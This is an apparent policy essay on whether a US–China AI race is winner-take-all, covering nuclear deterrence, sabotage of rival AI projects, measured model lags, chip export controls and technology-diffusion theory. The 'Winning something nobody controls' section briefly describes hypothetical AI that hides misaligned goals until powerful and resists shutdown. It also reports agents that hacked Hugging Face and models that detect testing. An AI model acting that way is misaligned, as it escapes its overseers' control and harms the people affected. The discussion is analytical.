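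Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Submarines could suddenly become vulnerable again. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could still lose many of its cities.

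Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which they move around and hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. An attacker would have to find and destroy these at about the same time as the submarines. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance for each target. In practice the failures wouldn't be independent, because a method that can find one submarine may find them all, and a hidden flaw may make it miss several.

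No one could test such an attack beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds of success for an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps. He cites Edward Geist, who argues in a 2023 book that combining all the sensor data well enough may be computationally impossible, and that a defender can make the task as hard as it likes by adding decoys. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If the system were wrong, China could use the surviving weapons against American cities.

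Cutting the rival's communications looks quicker, because it might need only software. Fearon answers that states can isolate their command systems from outside networks far more thoroughly than they do now, and use printed tables of random codes alongside encryption. The disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, but he thinks nuclear weapons might then be far from the worst problem.

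Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. The rival could fire missiles that change course unpredictably, or surround its warheads with decoys. It could also smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia, worried about American missile defences, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, countries could keep their missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

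The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view. It predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford enough systems to make a disarming strike realistic, while a country with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time. According to the version in AI Frontiers, mobile launchers are easy to destroy once the attacker knows their current positions accurately, and missile defence could reduce the number of weapons the first strike has to hit. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* adds that more precise missiles could disarm a country while killing relatively few people, so political leaders might find a strike easier to order.

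This argument is serious if the lead lasts for years, but much weaker if it lasts only a few months, because the attacker still has to build the sensors, interceptors and missiles while the rival watches. The rival could respond by hiding more weapons, and many of the hiding places on Fearon's list don't require advanced AI. Even a tenfold fall in the attacker's costs might not be enough if a decoy costs the defender a hundredth of what the attacker spends dealing with it.

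There are also reasons to doubt Fearon's confidence that deterrence would survive. He says it is hard to have a useful discussion if AI can do anything physics allows, so he looks for things it could not do, such as predicting a general's coin toss. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare humans guessing what a superintelligence could do to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it gives the leader no particular reason to expect its attack to work.

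Trying to disarm a rival could be dangerous even if it is impossible. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that states may keep adding AI to nuclear command systems in the hope of an advantage, despite the risk of false alarms. A weaker state that feared a disarming strike might automate its decision to retaliate, and Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

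### Sabotaging the other side's AI

A leader could leave its rival's nuclear weapons alone and try only to stop the rival from building equally good AI. It would need access to the rival's networks, or missiles that could reach its data centres. Bombing would be quick but would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state. Hacking is less provocative but may take longer to prepare. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took several years. Mateusz expects AI to automate writing the code for such an attack more easily than the spying and planning it requires. He adds that China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran, and would have strong reasons to protect its AI programme if it were trying to catch up.

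A leader could do much of this preparation before it pulled ahead, so the time required does not rule out sabotage. The harder question is when the sabotage could stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI improves partly through better algorithms and chips, and destroying a data centre does not undo that progress. In time, a rival might no longer need large, easily found data centres. The leader would have to keep attacking smaller and better-hidden projects, risking a war each time.

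The follower can use sabotage too, and has more reason to use it before the leader becomes too strong. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a proposal on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin secretly, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Each government would expect this response, so none would try. They thought such threats would be cheaper and more reliable than an all-out race.

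If MAIM works, it weakens the case that the race is winner-take-all, because the more completely one side could win, the more the others would risk to prevent it. The leader would then be in the most danger just before its lead became decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow superintelligence down rather than prevent it permanently, because algorithms and chips keep improving, though they still think deterrence is worth studying. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over research that looks harmless. Politicians might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly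 improving itself.

The threat therefore works only if the follower can see what is happening. Outsiders may struggle to tell how fast a company is moving, as Anthropic's decision to withhold METR's most informative evidence showed. The follower might attack because of a false alarm or miss a real bid for control. Secret sabotage creates another problem, which Karl Mueller discusses in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A victim that can't prove who damaged its data centre can't easily threaten to retaliate, so attackers might feel safer than they are. Each side might also blame the other for accidents.

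Fear of losing can also make governments hurry. A separate Lowy Institute article argues that if the first country to deploy AGI gains everything, mutual deterrence breaks down, and each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. The article calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is dangerous but fear the other side's success more. A government could also sabotage its rival while rushing its own project. MAIM would need a way for each side to check that the other had slowed down, or each would suspect that it alone had paused.

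### Offering a deal from a position of strength

The leader could also use its lead to bargain. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept common safety rules and limits on dangerous technology. According to Mateusz, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his proposal, a coalition of democracies would keep chips from its adversaries, build up military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to every country that supported it, until even the coalition's worst enemies preferred to join.

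A government can make such an offer in a day, without new weapons. But a rival that expects to catch up within a year has a strong reason to spend that year negotiating. Amodei's plan works only if withholding chips keeps the rival behind for much longer than that, and Mateusz doubted in early 2025 that it would. A rival that did not expect to catch up would worry that the leader was promising not to interfere while gaining the power to break that promise without punishment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the lack of a credible promise as one reason a threatened state might start a war. Future AI might help countries make binding commitments, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, but the weaker side would need to trust the system that made them binding.

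Timing is also a problem, because the deal becomes attractive once the leader has almost won, which is when the rival has the most to gain from sabotage. Rendall and colleagues say that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington could then either frighten Beijing into an agreement or overthrow its government with tolerable losses. They call this a tall order. A smaller deal, made while both sides still have something to offer, avoids some of these problems but leaves neither in control.

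### Winning something nobody controls

All of these plans assume that the winner's AI will do what the winner wants. Katja Grace, who has long disputed the idea of an AI arms race, questions this assumption in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). She imagines several cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so the other cities' hurry is no reason for a city to want the biggest horse inside its own walls.

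Grace argues that companies and governments may all be racing, but that doesn't prove that going fast is in their interest, even if they care only about themselves. Chess champions may play chess as hard as they can, but if the only prizes are for checkers, they are making a mistake. The comparison doesn't show whether winning the AI race would be good for the winner, but it does show that a supporter of racing needs some reason to think so besides the fact that others want to win.

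Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a country could lose to its rival, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third arises because developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to act on them. It could be dangerous without hating anyone, because more resources and protection from being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal.

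Rendall and colleagues have some evidence that present systems break rules. They cite METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them. This evidence shows that training does not reliably produce obedience, but it doesn't show that a future system would try to take over the world. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

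Losing control of the AI matters to the winner-take-all claim because it is most likely in the same conditions that would produce a large lead, as Alexander argued about a hard takeoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if somebody in that country still controls the AI.

They model this reasoning as a simple game in which two countries can each race or hold back. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

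| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first column, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing is no longer better in every case. If the other country holds back, racing and holding back both give 3, but if the other country races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Racing is therefore never worse in this table, so the case for restraint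 has to depend on something outside it, such as the chance that one country's restraint will lead the other to hold back too.

They acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the value of a mutual race could fall from 1 to below 0, and a country might do better to let its rival race alone. But a lone racer could also lose control of its AI, so the value of letting the rival race alone would fall below 0 too. The choice would then depend on how much more dangerous two hurried projects are than one.

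### Using the lead to be careful

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could escape control, and he sees this as a reason to stay well ahead. A government might need to stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff to check its systems, or move much of its compute from making AI more powerful to making it safe. If it had a two-year lead, it could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with only a two-month lead would almost certainly rush ahead, whatever the danger, because the same pause would put it four months behind.

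The arithmetic is right, but it matters how the country got its lead. A country that got ahead by working faster has already used up some of the time it hoped to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Aschenbrenner can answer that studying advanced AI requires having it, and that the systems themselves may help with safety research. He also wants to lengthen the lead by protecting the laboratories from spies, which delays the rival without requiring the leader to work faster.

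The leader would also have to be willing to pause. Pausing gives up part of the advantage that justified the race, and the officials who must order it may have spent years arguing that the country could never risk it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to pause, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. They add that an American monopoly could help someone seize power inside the United States, a danger that a longer lead would not reduce.

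Finally, a pause is safe only if the rival can't copy the leader's work. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that China could steal a finished AI system capable of doing AI research from an American laboratory, start its own takeoff, and overtake the United States by being less careful. If the leader paused for six months after such a theft, the rival would have six months to improve the same model.

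## How quickly do rivals catch up in AI?

Most measurements from late 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models three to eight months behind the best American ones. The figures vary partly because some measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use but not download, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, but American companies also publish some open-weight models, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed.

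The main figures come from three organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *Open-weight models* collects the group's results on particular skills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack into computer systems, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported the institute's results.

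| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | To October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, nine tests | May 2026 | About 8 months |
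| AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023 and includes gaps of four to 14 months, so it isn't directly comparable with the four-month figure for 2026. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in those years was American. First place changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, always from one American model to another.

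It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so that gap has narrowed, but the general lag Epoch measures for open-weight models grew from three months to four. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Stanford finding that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Stanford put the lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

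### Small gaps in scores

Chatbot Arena asks people to choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which, then turns their votes into chess-style ratings. The size of a 2.7 per cent lead is hard to interpret because the rating scale has no natural zero. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, the lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answers about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, by about the same margin, although the mini model does quite a bit worse on some other tests. Many of the questions people ask are probably too easy to separate two good models.

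A small difference in accuracy can also grow over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake 61 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time. According to Clark, AISI found that open-weight models were somewhat further behind in long hacking exercises than in narrow tests.

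A lag in months doesn't show how far ahead the leader is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months between the release of a new open-weight model and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. By this method, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its score of 51 matched GPT-5.4. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

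The same problem may explain an apparent mismatch in Epoch AI's figures. Epoch reports a lag of four months and a gap of eight points, but it also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months. The two measures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already available, scored 157.7. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That widened the gap from 6.1 points to 7.8, but Kimi K2.6 was still five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

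The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which extends from below GPT-5 to almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro, though some of the error probably shifts every model's score in the same direction.

### Choosing the tests and the models

Developers choose which results to publish. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, its own figures showed the model beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when CAISI and AISI then tested the model together, it was well behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks, though it beat GLM-5.2. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

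SPAR (2026), a research project covering 447 models, found that developers scored their own models five percentage points higher on average than independent evaluators did, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also found that the gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the measure.

Public tests have another weakness, because a model may have seen the questions in training. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. CAISI found a lag about that long for DeepSeek V4 Pro, using tests that included two private ones. However, private tests may exaggerate the gap if the outside companies that host the open models run them badly. CAISI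 also has an interest in the result, since it describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

Even so, CAISI judged both Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 to be behind the leading American models. It rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out (CAISI, 2026).

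A model that trails the leader can still be good enough for a lot of work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If an American company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. If both wait three months, the measured lag is correct. Comparisons of open-weight models may also miss some of China's progress, because Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models closed.

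### Four months from o1 to R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Earlier models began answering at once, while o1 first worked through a problem in many intermediate steps, so it could give better answers by using more compute on each question. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked in a similar way.

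*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that OpenAI's o1 helped rivals simply by showing that its method worked. Researchers had long speculated that using more computing power when a model answers would produce new abilities, but they didn't know whether the approach would scale. After o1, they could concentrate on a goal they knew was reachable. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect and gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

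Followers can also avoid some of the leader's costs. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train R1, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. Abiri puts the cost of training R1 at $6 million, against roughly $100 million for its American competitors, but adds that DeepSeek probably spent much more than that to develop it.

R1 did not bring DeepSeek level with OpenAI. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but didn't fully catch up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. OpenAI had already announced its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024. Still, four months was quick, since open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

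Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that some other Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success. Many of them took about six months to get close to the best open-weight models.

### How rivals copy the leader

Some AI companies publish their discoveries or models, which rivals can then use. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Open research doesn't always help the follower more, because companies with plenty of chips can also copy a poorer rival.

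Distillation tends to favour the follower. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while distilling R1 into another model can take as few as four billion. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach almost the same broad abilities with several times less compute, and that the savings can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics.

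The student model can't be too small, though. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also be better at the skills their developers targeted than at others, which might be why Kimi K3 did better on Moonshot's benchmarks than at hacking. And to reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, so a developer that copies another model still needs compute for this training.

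Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Abiri notes that a confidentiality agreement can't stop them from using their general skills at a new company. Abiri also reports that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. But the movement of researchers may favour the United States, since most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for price differences.

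Theft could be the fastest way to catch up, because a rival that stole a finished model would not have to train one. Arbel and Tokson think AI models in companies' networked data centres are easier targets than nuclear secrets in classified government buildings. In 2023, hackers stole internal details of OpenAI's work. A stolen model would bring the thief up to the leader's level, but the thief would still need researchers and chips to build the next one.

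Copying a new model takes time unless a rival steals it. Epoch points out that even a company that understood the model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. A rival can therefore stay close by copying, but to get ahead it has to discover something itself or get more compute.

### How much do chips matter?

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) combined. Epoch AI argues that a better algorithm doesn't remove such a gap if both sides can use it, because the richer company still has ten times the compute. The richer company can also run more experiments to find the next improvement. Epoch therefore doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute can fully keep up, even with distillation. It thinks Chinese models' lag behind American ones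 is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may well widen, but it is much less sure about later years.

The United States has tried to preserve its advantage by restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese chipmakers can't get extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in this equipment and in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because both depend on factories and manufacturing skill that rivals can't copy from a paper. They think AI advances spread to rivals much faster. But AI companies need advanced chips, so the lead in chipmaking may slow Chinese AI even if every algorithm becomes public.

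Abiri disagrees, arguing that export controls pushed Chinese companies to stockpile chips, rent computing abroad and design more efficient models. He notes that DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which are themselves restricted. He also cites a study that found no sign that the controls harmed innovation at 30 semiconductor companies. But the study's measures, patents and research budgets, don't show how many advanced chips China can make, and DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips.

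Abiri's larger argument is against dropping safety rules so that America can move faster. He says that a lead of a few months would not justify this, and that the lead soon disappears. His evidence that it disappears comes mainly from 2024, when the gap was closing quickly. Later figures support his claim that the lead is short, but American companies have stayed several months ahead. The controls may be one reason, but nobody can measure what the lag would have been without them.

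### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) claims that the United States could extend its lead from several months to between 12 and 24 months. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another estimate is that the United States would have access to about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if it tightened its controls.

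Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have stayed close by getting around American limits on chip exports. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The export rules don't prevent this, because they cover the sale of a chip but not its use from another country. Anthropic's other explanation is distillation.

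In the paper's first scenario, the United States closes these loopholes, stops most distillation and keeps China short of chipmaking equipment. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing because companies with more compute also discover better algorithms. In the second scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China could then gain the advantage by putting AI to use faster. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it would profit from the policies it recommends.

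A rough calculation shows what lag the chip figures might imply, though Anthropic doesn't derive its 12 to 24 months from them. If both countries' stocks of AI chips doubled every seven months, as the world's stock has lately, a country with an eleventh of the other's compute would be about 24 months behind in chips, because 11 is nearly three and a half doublings. The fivefold American advantage that Segal reported for May 2025 likewise equalled a lead of about 16 months. Yet Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average, so copying and efficiency seem to have made up more than half of the difference. If that continued, an elevenfold advantage would mean a lag of 10 to 11 months. To reach Anthropic's range, the United States would have to prevent some of the copying as well as widen the gap in chips.

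Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Even in his company's favourable scenario, the lead in 2028 is at most two years.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares the paper to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions, including that the competition will be decided in the next two years. Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that the date is now 2028. This point is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic says it expects such AI by 2028, which could still mean 2027.

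Ding's stronger objection is that countries may be slow to put AI to use. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of getting the model. Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, found that they took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes even ten years, a lead of a year or two in 2028 matters less, and the long-run drawbacks of export controls matter more. One drawback is that China may build its own advanced chip industry sooner. Anthropic anticipates this argument, saying that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began and that there is little evidence of it catching up.

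Ding says less about the lag itself. He doesn't dispute the chip figures. On distillation, he mostly remarks that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle book-piracy claims is in a poor position to complain, which doesn't tell us how much Chinese models depend on copying. A reader also objected that he barely considers AI that improves itself. Ding mentions the possibility, but responds with an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all of a product's code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the code. The experiment is good evidence that companies need time to adapt to AI, but a company that had already adapted could still use a short lead to speed up its research.

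### Does a faster leader speed up its rivals?

Arbel and Tokson argue that when an AI company speeds up, its rivals learn from it and speed up too, unlike in a footrace, where a runner who speeds up widens the gap. They conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have something comparable, and vice versa.

The story of o1 and R1 supports Arbel and Tokson's claim that progress speeds up, but it doesn't follow that the lead shrinks. If a follower always takes four months to copy a new model and the leader doubles its pace, the lag stays at four months but the gap in capability doubles. For the lag to shrink, the leader's progress would have to help the follower more than it helps the leader. That may have happened with o1, which they say moved the competition away from chips and towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. It is less likely when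 an advance comes from a larger training run, because a rival that learns about it still needs the chips.

Their argument is more convincing as a warning. If American companies reach a dangerous ability a year earlier, and Chinese companies still follow four months later, China has it about eight months before America would otherwise have had it. Racing has kept America ahead, but it has given both countries less time to prepare.

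Withholding a model would make it harder for rivals to catch up, because they can't distil a model they can't use. It would do less to stop them from learning what is possible. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview but announced what it could do, and its own paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the model to an automatic Gatling gun against China's swords. A company could also keep the model's existence secret, but employees could still leave for a competitor and spies could steal the model.

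Keeping its best model private also costs a company revenue that could have extended its lead, since AI companies pay for chips partly by selling access to their best models. The company might accept the loss if the model sped up its own research enough. But American models replace each other in first place so often that its customers might leave for another American company long before a Chinese one caught up.

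## Does the country with the best models gain the most from them?

American companies sell access to their best models in many countries, and Chinese companies give away models that are only months behind. A country could therefore build the best AI and still gain less from AI than a country that used it better. Jeffrey Ding, who doubts that a lead in 2028 would decide much, thinks something like this happened in past industrial revolutions.

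### Inventing a technology and adopting it

In his 2024 book, Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy faster than their rivals do, even if someone else invented it. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of the book, explains that such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and makes other new technologies more valuable. The older theory is that countries rise by dominating new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and earning monopoly profits from them.

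Rough arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If a new industry that makes up 3 per cent of an economy doubles its productivity, total output rises by about 3 per cent. If a new technology makes the other 97 per cent of the economy only a tenth more productive, total output rises by nearly 10 per cent.

Such gains come slowly because people have to change how they work. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done. But rearranging them often required a new building and engineers who knew how to plan it.

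Ding's theory is therefore mostly about engineers. A few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent a technology, but every industry needs people who can adapt it. A country has to train them in large numbers and give them ways to learn from researchers and other industries. In Britain's Industrial Revolution, trade associations connected a large class of mechanical and civil engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands to the gradual spread of iron machinery throughout the economy, giving much less credit to the fast-growing cotton industry.

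The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914, although it was "very far from the scientific research frontier", as Ding told The Wire China. The American strength was in machine tools, which cut and shape wood and metal. As these became more precise, manufacturers could make parts so alike that they fit any copy of the product without workers having to file them by hand. Gunmakers used this method first, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. All these industries drilled and ground metal, so a better tool for one usually helped the others. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and common standards for things like screw threads made it easier to use parts from different suppliers. Even in chemicals, where Germany had the star chemists and led the research, American companies did more to spread the basic processes to other industries.

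In the 1980s Japan led the world in consumer electronics and semiconductors, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, so the older theory implies that it should have overtaken the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to computers spreading faster and more widely through the American economy. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, consider this case strong support for his theory. It is only one case, though, and Japan also had a financial crash in the early 1990s.

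The main criticism is that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. Daniel Drezner objects that it gives no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. If green energy turned out to have wider uses than AI, a country that had prepared for AI might have built the wrong institutions. Wei and Solingen have a similar worry about the institutions, which Ding seems to judge good because the technology spread. If a country's engineering schools count as good only because the country succeeded, their quality can't explain its success.

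To avoid this circularity, someone would have to rate each country's institutions before knowing the result. Ding has in effect done this for AI by judging in his book that the United States is better placed than China to train the people who will spread AI through the economy. Nobody can check this yet, but his theory would be weakened if China trained these people faster, or if the United States trained them and still fell behind.

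Ding's claim also has limits. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he is explaining how technology raised Britain's productivity if technology was the main cause, not giving a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. He does not rule out that a short lead could win a war.

### Who benefited from aircraft carriers?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has a theory about armed forces, called adoption-capacity theory, that resembles Ding's theory about economies. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the effects of a military innovation depend on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. If money is the main obstacle, rich and established powers benefit most. If organisational change is the main obstacle, a newer and more flexible force may benefit while an old one falls behind. Few countries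 manage to adopt an innovation that demands a lot of both, and those that do can keep their advantage for a long time.

Aircraft carriers required a lot of both. In 1918 Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. Britain also had the world's largest navy and the most experience flying aircraft from ships. Yet by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at fighting with carriers.

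Money was part of the reason, but organisation mattered too. In April 1918 the British government moved the navy's aircraft and pilots into the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not fully regain control of carrier aviation until 1939. An ambitious naval officer had little reason to specialise in flying, and the air force cared more about bombers. The US Navy set up its own Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and a 1926 law reserved the command of carriers for officers trained in aviation, so flying became a way to get promoted. American officers also experimented in large annual exercises and found, for example, that a carrier could operate many more aircraft if it parked some of them on the deck.

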